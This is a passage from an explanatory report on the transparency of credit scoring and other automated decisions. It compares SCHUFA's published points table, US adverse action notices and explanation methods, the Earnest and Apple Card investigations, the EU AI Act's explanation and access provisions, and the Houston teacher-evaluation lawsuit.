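The judges left the burden of proof with the claimant but made it much lighter, because three parties are involved and none of them has all the information. He has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that this company, or an affiliated one, made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. Courts then presume that the score was decisive, unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that presumption. The ruling expressly departs from the stricter standard of OLG München and several other higher regional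 courts.

SCHUFA must also explain more than it did in its letter to the man. According to Pfitzer, it must state the criteria behind its ratings of each type of data, which run from "++" to "–", and how it weights the types against each other. It must also explain obvious puzzles, such as why the man's scores differed so widely. A blanket claim of trade secrecy does not excuse it from this. But the GDPR does not entitle people to the formula, or to information about how scientifically sound the scoring model is.

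SCHUFA formally won the appeal. The lower court had treated it as irrelevant whether the score had harmed the man, and parts of its order were too vague. Four cases must now go back to Dresden for a new hearing (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026).

The lawsuits concern the old score, but Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), warns that the rulings still set a dangerous precedent. Someone who wants to check their score before applying for a mortgage has no right under the ruling to an explanation of the calculation, because no lender has yet used the score against them. A published table removes this problem, since anyone can use it at any time.

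### A score that people can add up

SCHUFA introduced the new score on 17 March 2026. It runs from 100 to 999 points, and a higher number indicates better credit, according to Particle.news' *Schufa to Launch Simpler, Transparent Credit Score With Free Digital Access*. People can look it up for free after registering. The score is the sum of the points a person receives for twelve criteria, which include the age of their oldest credit card, how long they have lived at their current address, and enquiries from companies.

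This example, with invented points, shows how a person can check such a score. Suppose SCHUFA gives someone a score of 620 because its file says they moved a year ago, although they have lived at the same address for twelve years.

| Criterion | SCHUFA's record | Points | Correct record | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest credit card | 1 year | 40 | 1 year | 40 |
| Time at current address | 1 year | 30 | 12 years | 80 |
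| Recent enquiries | 3 | 50 | 3 | 50 |
| Nine other criteria | | 500 | | 500 |
| Total | | 620 | | 670 |

The person can see that the entry is wrong and that it lowered their score by 50 points. They could also tell if SCHUFA had reported a score that the entries in the file don't account for, such as 600 when the points add up to 620. A table like this makes LG Landshut's view that a score cannot be incorrect hard to maintain, because the person can check the sum even if people disagree about whether 620 is a fair assessment of them.

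SCHUFA also loses the opportunity for explanation hacking, because the person sees all twelve criteria at once and can decide which to pursue.

### What people could and could not dispute

Three months after the change, the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) published *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report on complaints about the new score. It draws on cases that advice centres recorded from March to May 2026. The centres describe cases in detail when they find them particularly striking, so the report cannot show how common the problems are, but it does show what happened to some people who tried to use the table against SCHUFA.

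One man, much like the person in the example, found what he considered an error in the recorded age of his address. SCHUFA would correct it only if he supplied an official certificate of residence, which he would have to pay for. He said SCHUFA did not tell him where the wrong entry came from. A second man asked for information and a correction in early April and had received no answer a month later. A third requested a review because he disagreed with his rating, and SCHUFA replied that the score was correct and could not be changed.

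Other people objected to the criteria. A customer who regularly compared prices lost points for switching providers, and another asked what his home had to do with his finances. A 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA treated the normal circumstances of his age as a risk. Another complainant said he needed to have held a credit card for 15 years, which is impossible for someone of 22. Readers can check a published table to see whether age itself earns points, but a criterion such as the age of a credit card can disadvantage young people without mentioning age.

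These objections are more specific than any the woman in the Wiesbaden case could have raised in 2018, when she did not know the criteria. But they are objections to the rule, so recalculating the score does not help settle them. One man with more than €300,000 in ready money and no debts scored 695, and his points may have been added up correctly.

One man whose rating fell in the switch from the old system to the new one complained that he still could not tell which factors were responsible. vzbv sees this as a lack of transparency by SCHUFA. Part of the difficulty may be that the table explains only the new score. To explain the fall, SCHUFA would also have to explain the old score, which it had kept secret.

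### What recalculation cannot show

To find out whether the points are justified, a challenger needs to know how often people in each category defaulted. In the Bayreuth case, SCHUFA told the court that people who move often are frequently hard for creditors to reach or fail to pay. The woman did not contradict this, and the judges saw nothing unlawful in using the number of previous addresses. To contradict it effectively, she would have needed repayment data comparing people who had moved often with otherwise similar people who had not. A points table contains no such data, and the Federal Court of Justice has now ruled that the GDPR does not entitle her to information about the soundness of the model.

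A regulator or auditor would be better placed to make that comparison. Germany has also passed a new provision on scoring, section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, which is due to apply from November 2026. vzbv expects it to strengthen people's rights but thinks it is still unclear how anyone will ensure that the data and models are valid.

Publishing the table may also make the score less accurate over time. Some people told the advice centres that they now felt forced to consider the effect on their score before changing providers. If many people keep an old credit card only for the points, the card's age will be a weaker sign of how reliably they pay. A model with twelve criteria may also leave out facts that the older one, with its 250 possible factors, included. These are reasonable objections to a simple model, but they do much less to justify keeping the rule secret from someone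 who has already been refused a loan. That person needs to know which rule SCHUFA applied to them, even if the rule could be more accurate.

SCHUFA's table helps most in disputes over a wrong entry or a wrong sum. For those errors, an interpretable model is clearly better than a post-hoc explanation because people can check the result without SCHUFA's cooperation. But as in CK's case, they need to know which score the lender received. If a lender uses a special scorecard, as TeamBank did, the public table will not reproduce the result.

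The table also doesn't show what a lender does with the score. The Federal Court of Justice's presumption helps people establish that the score mattered, but not how many points they were short. The person in the example can prove that SCHUFA should have given them 670 points instead of 620, but only the lender can tell them what score it requires. If it requires 650, they were refused because of the error, and if it requires 700, they would have been refused anyway.

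## United States: the letter that gives reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, an applicant who is refused credit can get the reasons without going to court. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, requires a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice, a letter that gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to ask for them. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under the Act, gives the lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to send the notice.

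According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), Congress required lenders to give reasons so that applicants could improve their credit or fix errors, and because it expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. The second purpose doesn't depend on anyone contesting a letter. An officer of one lender said that the duty makes developers ask themselves, "Are you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?" But that question would do little to deter a lender that can send an innocuous reason in place of the real one, so both purposes require the reasons to be true.

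### What the notice must contain

Under Regulation B, as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, a lender may not simply write that the applicant missed its qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, adds in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender must give the real reason even if its connection with repayment is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. If a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must mention the bankruptcy. The rules set no fixed number of reasons, but according to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help.

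The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The person in the SCHUFA example could see the wrong entry and how much it lowered their score. An American applicant might learn only that length of residence mattered, without seeing the recorded figure, the points given for it or the lender's pass mark.

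A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), provides some of what is missing. It covers the reports that credit bureaus and similar companies sell about people. A lender that used such a report must say so and disclose any credit score it relied on, with up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries. These factors explain the score, but under the commentary, listing them does not satisfy the duty to explain the lender's own decision. Employers, landlords and insurers must also send FCRA notices when they act on a report, as the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) points out.

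Credit Plainly's consumer guide *Adverse Action Notice* says that the applicant can request a free copy of the credit report within 60 days and dispute its contents. An applicant who has always paid on time but reads "delinquent credit obligations" in the letter therefore knows what to look for in the report. But this works only for data that came from a report. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that when a lender refuses an applicant after checking their rental history, the applicant's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. If the lender worked out the rent payments from the applicant's own bank statements, there may be no report to dispute.

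### How the comparison group decides the reason

Many lenders use scorecards, which are points tables like SCHUFA's, and refuse anyone whose total is below a pass mark. Nearly every applicant could have scored higher on several factors, so the lender needs a way to pick the principal reasons. The commentary describes two ways to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. The lender can use the average of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or the average of all applicants.

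Suppose a scorecard has two factors and a pass mark of 110.

| | Card use | Credit history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Average just above the pass mark | 50 | 65 | 115 |
| Shortfall against that group | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Average of all applicants | 75 | 60 | 135 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 35 | 20 | 55 |

The applicant did worst on credit history when compared with people who barely passed, but worst on card use when compared with everyone. The results differ because many people who barely pass use their cards heavily and make up for it with a long history. If the letter gives one reason, it could therefore be either of these for the same applicant, scorecard and refusal, depending on which group the lender uses.

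The commentary permits both methods and any other that produces "substantially similar" results to either. This standard is loose because the two approved methods can contradict each other. The commentary also lets lenders calculate the averages either when they develop the scorecard or later, when they use it, and the averages may have changed by then. In this case, the lender could avoid the problem by naming both factors. But with twelve factors and room for four reasons, the choice of group can still determine which factors the applicant is not told about.

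### From scorecards to machine-learning models

More complex models don't give each factor its own points, so lenders can't find the reasons by subtracting points. Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed another method in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method compares the refused applicant with the profile of an approved one. It first groups related inputs into factors that a lender can put in a letter. It then replaces the approved person's values with the applicant's, one factor at a time, and records how much each replacement raises the predicted risk, measured as ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of default. Like SHAP, it averages each factor's effect over all possible orders of replacement, and the factors with the largest averages become the reasons. On an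 ordinary scorecard, this gives the same answer as subtracting the applicant's points from the approved person's.

The approved profile now serves as the comparison group, and the lender has to choose it. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns against being reassured because the contributions add up exactly. The sum shows that the method has accounted for the whole difference between the applicant and the profile, but not that the lender chose a suitable profile. A large contribution from a group of inputs also doesn't identify which input to put in the letter. If "revolving credit" lowered the score, the cause could be a high balance, a low credit limit or heavy use of the limit. A challenger who was told that the cause was a low limit could use a card statement to show if it had been recorded wrongly. A lender cannot reliably avoid the grouping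 by running SHAP on the separate inputs and adding up their shares, because the sum generally differs from the group's own share.

Accuracy is also hard to define for a list of reasons. Imagine a model that deducts 50 points for an unpaid bill, an insolvency or both, and 20 points for a short credit history. An applicant with all three loses 70 points, and the lender wants to know whether "insolvency" or "short credit history" is the better single reason. One test removes a factor and measures how many points the applicant regains. By this test the short history is the better reason, because removing it restores 20 points, while removing the insolvency restores none, as the model still deducts 50 for the unpaid bill. Another test keeps only one factor and measures how many points the applicant still loses. By this test the insolvency is the better reason, because it alone accounts for 50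 points and the short history for 20. The Wells Fargo method would assign 25 points each to the insolvency and the unpaid bill, and 20 to the short history. If the insolvency and the unpaid bill belonged to someone else with the same name, the applicant would not learn of the mistake from a letter that mentioned only the short history.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two kinds of test, and a third that checks whether the contributions predict changes in the score, can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of test must depend on the explanation's purpose. Applying this to the Wells Fargo method, they find that the credit rules support some of its choices and leave others open. A regulator can still show that a letter is false if the lender names a factor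 the model never used, but it is much harder to show that the lender named the third most important factor instead of the first.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) measures how consistent SHAP's results are for models that predict credit card default. It uses Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings of the factors agree and would be 0 for the two opposite rankings in the scorecard example. An auditor can reasonably demand consistency, since two applicants with the same file should get the same letter. But a method that gave the same wrong ranking every time would also score 1.

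### The circulars on complex algorithms

In May 2022 the CFPB stated in Circular 2022-03 that a lender cannot excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by arguing that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". It added in a footnote that explanations from approximate models might not be accurate enough. This put many post-hoc explanations in doubt, including those from LIME.

The second circular, in September 2023, concerned the checklist of reasons in the regulation's sample forms. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023), lenders may not rely on the checklist when its reasons don't accurately or specifically identify the real ones. A lender whose model relies on something unusual therefore has to describe it, even if the sample form has no box for it.

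The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it survived the withdrawal. Neither contains an exception for complicated models, and, as Shanklin and colleagues note, the official commentary is also unchanged. Losing the footnote on approximate models hurts challengers more, because the commentary doesn't say how close an approximation must be. Lawyers can still cite the withdrawn documents, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has published advice on using them in court. A judge may find their reasoning persuasive, but a lender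 can reply that the agency no longer stands by it.

### Earnest and the drop-down menu

Two months after the withdrawal, Massachusetts enforced the federal rules on notices. On 10 July 2025 it announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used automated models to approve and price loans. The state Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that ended the investigation, accuses Earnest of sending incorrect or unspecific notices, among other things. Earnest denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on the allegations.

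According to the attorney general, employees who refused an application by hand could choose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Various versions of the menu lacked some of the educational factors that the models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school, the type of degree, or the average loan default rate of the school's former students. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee with no insight into the model then had to work out why it had refused the application.

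An applicant whom Earnest refused because of their college could therefore have received a letter that gave a different reason. The letter would have looked accurate, and the applicant might have spent months improving the wrong thing. The attorney general could discover the problem because the investigation covered Earnest's menus, policies and internal messages. The agreement does not give the number of incorrect notices, so the allegations show how a lender can come to give false reasons but not how often this happens.

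Earnest agreed to adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions and can check every reason on every notice. For each application, it must also record the inputs, the model's prediction and how it used that prediction. It must keep an inventory of its models with their parameters and dates of use. With these records, an examiner could reconstruct an old refusal even after Earnest had replaced the model. The attorney general can obtain the records on request, but the agreement gives applicants no right to see them.

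### Discrimination claims after April 2026

The attorney general also alleged that Earnest's use of the schools' default rates until 2017 had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. This was a claim of disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others. Regulation B had recognised such claims for almost fifty years under its "effects test". A lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

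The CFPB abolished the effects test for disparate impact in a rule of 22 April 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* quotes the new text, which states that the Act does not provide for the test. Neutral criteria now violate the regulation only if a lender designs or applies them as proxies for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or disadvantage people. The rule did not change the section on adverse action notices. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces consumer law, has stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims too.

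The revised regulation took effect on 21 July 2026 and still applied in early December. Fair-housing groups and two companies had sued in May, but according to Consumer Finance Monitor they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community lenders and developers filed on 29 October. NCLC argues that courts can reject the CFPB's reading of the Act. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. Meanwhile, mortgage applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some states, including Massachusetts, have strong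 laws of their own.

The change makes an honest notice less useful to someone who suspects discrimination. Under the old rule, a letter that mentioned a school's default rate identified a practice, and a challenger could use statistics to try to show that the practice harmed one group more than others. Under the new rule, the challenger must also show why the lender chose that factor. No adverse action notice contains this information, which is more likely to appear in internal messages like those the attorney general obtained from Earnest.

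### What a short list of reasons can reveal

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan treat the American letters and counterfactual explanations as variants of one approach, since both highlight a few features and withhold the rest. Such explanations appeal to lenders because they work with any model and don't require its disclosure. But the three researchers argue that the usefulness of these explanations depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

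Explanations that tell borrowers which features counted against them depend on several assumptions. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, but a borrower who changes jobs to earn more may lose points for length of employment. Another is that a lender can use the training data to compare unlike features. The distance measure of Wachter and colleagues does this using each feature's typical variation, which shows how common a difference is, not how hard it would be for this person to achieve. A third is that a feature matters only to the loan, although working longer hours for a higher income affects the rest of someone's life. The explanations also assume that the model will stay the same and that increasing a favorable feature always helps.

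Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan conclude that whoever selects the features to disclose gains considerable power over the applicant. To select well, a lender would need to know a great deal about the applicant's life, which is hard to reconcile with respecting their autonomy. The lender could disclose more features and leave the choice to the applicant, but that would reveal more of the model.

Much of this criticism concerns recourse. Someone who wants a past refusal overturned doesn't need to know whether a longer credit history is achievable, or whether the model will be the same next year. But the lender's power to select which reasons to list is a problem for them too, as the scorecard example shows. A defender of the letters can answer that even a short, badly chosen list exposes errors in the data. A person can recognise that "bankruptcy" is wrong without access to the model, and can use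 the list to decide where to look in a long credit report. Errors that take many points off a score are also more likely to appear on the list than trivial ones. The list is therefore more help than Huang and Grote's mortgage applicant could expect from a single counterfactual.

The reasons in the letter can help applicants find conspicuous errors, but an error can decide the case without being listed first. Suppose the applicant received 40 points for card use instead of 75 because the credit bureau recorded too low a limit. The correct total is 115, above the pass mark of 110. Yet a lender that compares the applicant with people who barely passed would list credit history first, since the shortfall on card use is only 10 points. If the letter gave only that reason, the applicant would check the wrong part of the report. Including card use as a second reason would give them a chance of finding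 the mistake.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and to give them a way to correct it, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The applicant in the example could then find the wrong limit if card use was among the reasons. They would still need the points and the pass mark to know whether the error had caused the refusal.

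## The Apple Card inquiry: a regulator that examined the data

The American rules on adverse action notices protect people whom a lender refuses. They did not help two women whose low credit limits caused a public dispute in November 2019, because the lender had approved both of them. Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs had launched the Apple Card three months earlier. People could apply for the credit card on an iPhone and start using it within minutes. Apple advertised it as "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman Sachs set the credit policy, made the lending decisions and ran customer service.

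According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the dispute began when a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where spouses generally own jointly what they acquire during the marriage. He blamed sex discrimination and complained that a customer service agent could not explain the algorithms or the difference in limits. New cardholders had to wait six months before the bank would consider a higher limit. A co-founder of Apple replied that he had received far better terms than his wife, although they shared their accounts and assets.

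Within days the bank reviewed both couples' files, raised the women's limits to match their husbands' and abolished the waiting period. But nobody outside the bank could tell whether it had treated the women unfairly.

### What the regulator examined

The Department supervises banks chartered in New York, including Goldman Sachs, which issued the Apple Card, and enforces state and federal laws against discrimination in lending. It reviewed several thousand pages of records and written answers from Goldman Sachs and Apple, and interviewed witnesses and complainants. It also obtained the data behind the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints.

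The Department looked for two kinds of discrimination. One was disparate treatment, the intentional use of a characteristic such as sex or marital status. It found no policy that gave women lower limits and no evidence that the bank judged them by a different standard. The other was disparate impact. Here the Department used regression analysis, a statistical method that compares people while holding other facts about them constant. A simple version for credit limits looks like this:

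limit = a + b × woman + c₁ × credit score + c₂ × income + …

The variable "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. A computer finds the values of a, b and the c's that best fit the data. The value of b is then the estimated difference between the limits of women and men who have the same credit score, income and so on. These invented figures show how the result can differ from a plain comparison of averages:

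| Credit score | Limit | Share of women with this score | Share of men with this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | $5,000 | 75% | 25% |
| 740 | $7,000 | 25% | 75% |

Women receive an average limit of $5,500 and men $6,500. But everyone with the same score gets the same limit, so b is zero and the whole gap comes from differences in scores.

The Department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar Apple Card outcomes, and found no violation of fair lending law. It also asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decision about each person who had complained to the Department. In every case the bank could name the factors, such as the credit score, debts, income or missed payments, and the decisions appeared to follow its credit policy. Spouses who shared their finances typically had different credit scores. Sometimes only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one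 had several cards and a credit line while the other had a single card.

### Why one letter would not have been enough

Even if a letter had truthfully cited a short credit history, the entrepreneur's wife could not have learned from it whether the bank would have given more credit to a man with the same history. Her husband would have been a poor comparison if his file differed from hers in several ways, but the Department could compare the women in its data with men whose files resembled theirs.

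The Department also needed to know which variables the model used and what the bank's policies allowed. Outcomes can reveal a gap between women and men, but a regulator has to know what caused the gap before deciding whether it is lawful. The Department found that Goldman Sachs had a programme for keeping prohibited characteristics out of its lending policy and model. It could compare that programme with the actual decisions, since the policies alone would not show how the bank applied them.

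The evidence cleared the lender, which gives honest lenders a reason to welcome such access. The finding carries more weight than a denial from Goldman Sachs would have, because the Department ran the test itself. But the public still has to trust the Department, which did not publish the variables in its regression or the size of any remaining difference, or explain how it identified which applicants were women. If it misclassified some applicants, a real gap would look smaller than it was.

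The Department did criticise how the bank had treated its customers. Goldman Sachs gave the regulator reasons for every complainant's result, although the entrepreneur had suspected a "black box" whose results nobody could explain. The bank could have given customers the same reasons, though the Department noted that federal law does not require lenders to explain the limits and interest rates they offer. The Department also found that the bank seemed unprepared, in its rush to launch the card, for results that would surprise people.

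Goldman Sachs and Apple responded mainly with recourse. The Apple Card website began to describe, in general terms, the data behind credit decisions. In June 2020 the companies introduced Path to Apple Card, a programme that gives some refused applicants steps to follow, such as paying down debts. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had qualified for a card. These measures don't help a customer who thinks her limit was wrong from the start, but abolishing the six-month wait lets her ask for a review at once.

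### Where the regression could mislead

With so many applicants, chance is unlikely to have hidden a large gap. If half of 400,000 cardholders were women and limits had a standard deviation of $5,000, the standard error of the difference between men's and women's average limits would be about $16, so even a $50 gap would stand out. The facts that a regression holds constant are a more serious weakness.

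In the table, the lender passes the test because the test is based on the assumption that the credit score is a fair measure. Suppose that women with a score of 700 actually repay as reliably as men with 740, and score lower only because fewer of them have their names on a mortgage. The score then reduces each of these women's credit by $2,000, but b is still zero. The Department acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination. Its example was payday loans, small and expensive loans that many people use because they have little access to banks. Payday lenders typically don't report repaid loans to the credit bureaus, but unpaid ones frequently appear in credit reports. A borrower can therefore lose points for failing to repay without gaining any for repaying.

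To detect such a bias, the Department would have had to compare how reliably women and men with the same score repaid their debts. There was not yet enough repayment history to do this, since the oldest Apple Card accounts were about three months old when the complaints began. The Department also did not report looking for another model that predicted repayment equally well with a smaller gap between women and men. Under the effects test, which still applied at the time, the existence of such a model could have made the bank's practice unlawful.

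Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If a lender gave married women $500 less than comparable men and an equal number of single women $500 more, b would be zero. The complaints on Twitter concerned wives, but the Department did not report a separate result for married women.

A regression also does not show whether the applicants' files were correct. The Department cited a 2013 Federal Trade Commission finding that 5% of consumers' credit reports contained errors serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. At that rate, about 20,000 of 400,000 applicants would have had such an error. If the errors were equally common and equally costly among women and men, the regression would not detect them.

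### What European authorities may demand

A European regulator investigating a similar complaint could use the AI Act, a 2024 EU law that sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include assessing people's creditworthiness, but not detecting financial fraud. Under *Article 74*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the national authority that supervises a bank normally also oversees the AI systems the bank uses in its financial services.

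The developer of a high-risk system must give this authority full access to the documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test the system, as far as the authority needs them for its work. Under Article 21, the developer must also provide the system's logs, the automatic records of its operation, if the developer controls them and the authority gives reasons for its request. The authority may see the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and has either exhausted the tests and checks possible with the developer's data and documents or found them insufficient.

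These powers would not automatically give the authority the kind of evidence that the New York regulator used. Development data are what a model learned from, and they don't include a lender's later decisions, such as those on the 400,000 applicants in the Apple Card inquiry. To examine such decisions, the authority would need the logs or the lender's own records, which it might have to obtain under its other supervisory powers. But if the development data include borrowers' sex and repayment history, the authority can check whether women repay more reliably than their scores predict, which was not possible for the Apple Card because it was too new.

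Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can also get documents. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, they ask the authority that supervises the system, and that authority must, if necessary, request the material from the developer or the organisation using the system. The amendment also strengthens the European Commission's AI Office, which directly supervises certain systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. The Office can order companies to explain these systems and preserve data.

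### The right to an explanation in Article 86

*Article 86*, in the same European Commission edition, gives the person affected a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the organisation bases its decision on the output of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

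Unlike the GDPR right in the Dun & Bradstreet case, this one does not require a fully automated decision. It could therefore help people like the Austrian job seekers whose advisers made the final decision, if the software counts as high-risk. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect that classification. The duty to explain also falls on the organisation that makes the decision. A lender that uses a SCHUFA score might have to disclose the pass mark it applies, which is arguably a main element of a refusal and is not in SCHUFA's points table.

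But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so people will usually rely on the GDPR when a decision is fully automated. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that this overlap may limit the practical effect of Article 86.

A woman whose lender approved her but gave her a low credit limit could still invoke Article 86 if she could show that the limit affected her significantly. She would learn only about her own case. To learn how the lender treated comparable men, she would need the supervising authority, to which she can complain under Article 85.

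### Which provisions apply now

The July 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and lists the exceptions. Articles 74 and 86, in Chapter IX, are not among them, so on the wording of the text both already apply.

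| Provision | Start date |
|---|---|
| Authorities' access to documents, data and source code (Article 74) | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Developers' and users' duties for Annex III systems, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Until December 2027, the documents that an authority has a right to see may not exist. FEDIL's *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation, lists technical documentation and automatic logging among the postponed duties. Authorities effectively cannot obtain source code either, because they may demand it only to assess requirements that do not apply yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported after the amendment that several member states had yet to appoint the authorities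 that would make these requests for certain systems.

A lender could argue that Article 86 does not apply before December 2027, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and until then no system legally counts as high-risk. The argument has some force, but Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and the legislators did not include Article 86 in the sections they postponed. They justified the delay partly by the late arrival of technical standards, which a lender hardly needs in order to tell an applicant why it refused a loan.

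According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, a system lawfully on the market before the relevant cut-off date can remain in use without additional obligations as long as its design does not change significantly. On a broad reading, this would also exempt a lender with an old model from Article 86. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. For now, the GDPR is therefore a safer basis for challenging a fully automated refusal.

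## Teachers in Houston and drivers in Amsterdam: litigants who asked to check the system

A regulator like New York's can demand a bank's records under its own powers, but a litigant needs a court order to get records from the other side, which often objects that they contain trade secrets. Teachers in Texas and ride-hailing drivers in Europe went to court over automated systems that could lead to them losing their jobs. Both groups wanted enough information to challenge the results themselves.

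### A secret score for teachers

From 2011 to 2015, the public school district of Houston rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the statewide average for the same grade or course. Dividing the difference by its standard error, which indicates how much it could vary by chance, gave an index with five ratings:

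| Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Under −2 | Well below |

If a teacher's students fall 2.98 points short of average growth and the standard error is 1.5, the index is −1.99 and the rating is "below". With a shortfall of 3.02 points, the index is −2.01 and the rating is "well below". An expert for the teachers wrote that there was no meaningful difference between two teachers with these results.

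The difference could still end a teacher's career, as the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas recounts in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. In 2012 the district made low value-added results a reason not to renew a contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15% of its "ineffective" teachers, defined as those with a result of −2 or lower. It never came close to this goal, but about a quarter of these teachers left in the 2013–14 school year.

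Nine teachers and their union sued the district in 2014.

### What the teachers' expert could not reproduce

The district told teachers how the model worked in general and which students it had linked to them, but conceded that they could not recalculate their scores from this information. The district did not check the scores either, because SAS kept the method secret even from the district.

The teachers' expert saw far more of the underlying code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores. The expert testified that doing so would require SAS's equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions. The expert could comment on the method in general, and conceded that there was pretty good evidence that the scores correlated with effectiveness, defined as a teacher's influence on standardised test results. But nobody outside SAS could tell whether it had calculated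 a particular teacher's score correctly.

People need only their own records to check the sum with SCHUFA's points table, but a Houston teacher would also have needed other people's records, because each score depended on how other teachers' students had done. The district told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying SAS to run the whole analysis again, which might change everyone else's results. It therefore would not promptly correct even a mistake it knew about.

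### Why the court let the claim proceed

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law, and a public school teacher's contract can count as property. Earlier rulings by the region's federal appeals court require a school that dismisses a teacher to give the reason in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. The American judges, like the Court of Justice in the Dun & Bradstreet case, judged an explanation by what its recipient could do with it.

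The most important precedent was a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers. The government had dismissed them because a laboratory reported cocaine in their urine, but the samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had received a description of the laboratory's methods and had questioned its director. The appeals court found this insufficient and overturned the dismissals because the controllers had a right to test the result for themselves. The Houston judge, Stephen Smith, held that the teachers had the same right.

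The district replied that due process does not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but added that the district could not use those secrets to justify violating its employees' rights. If a public body cannot explain a score well enough for people to check it, it must stop using the score for dismissals, and the company can keep its secret. This solution is neater than the balancing European courts do, but it works only if the organisation can do without the system.

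The district also argued that the score was just one factor and that a hearing officer could ignore it. Smith found this hard to believe because the district had set a goal of removing 85% of the teachers with low scores.

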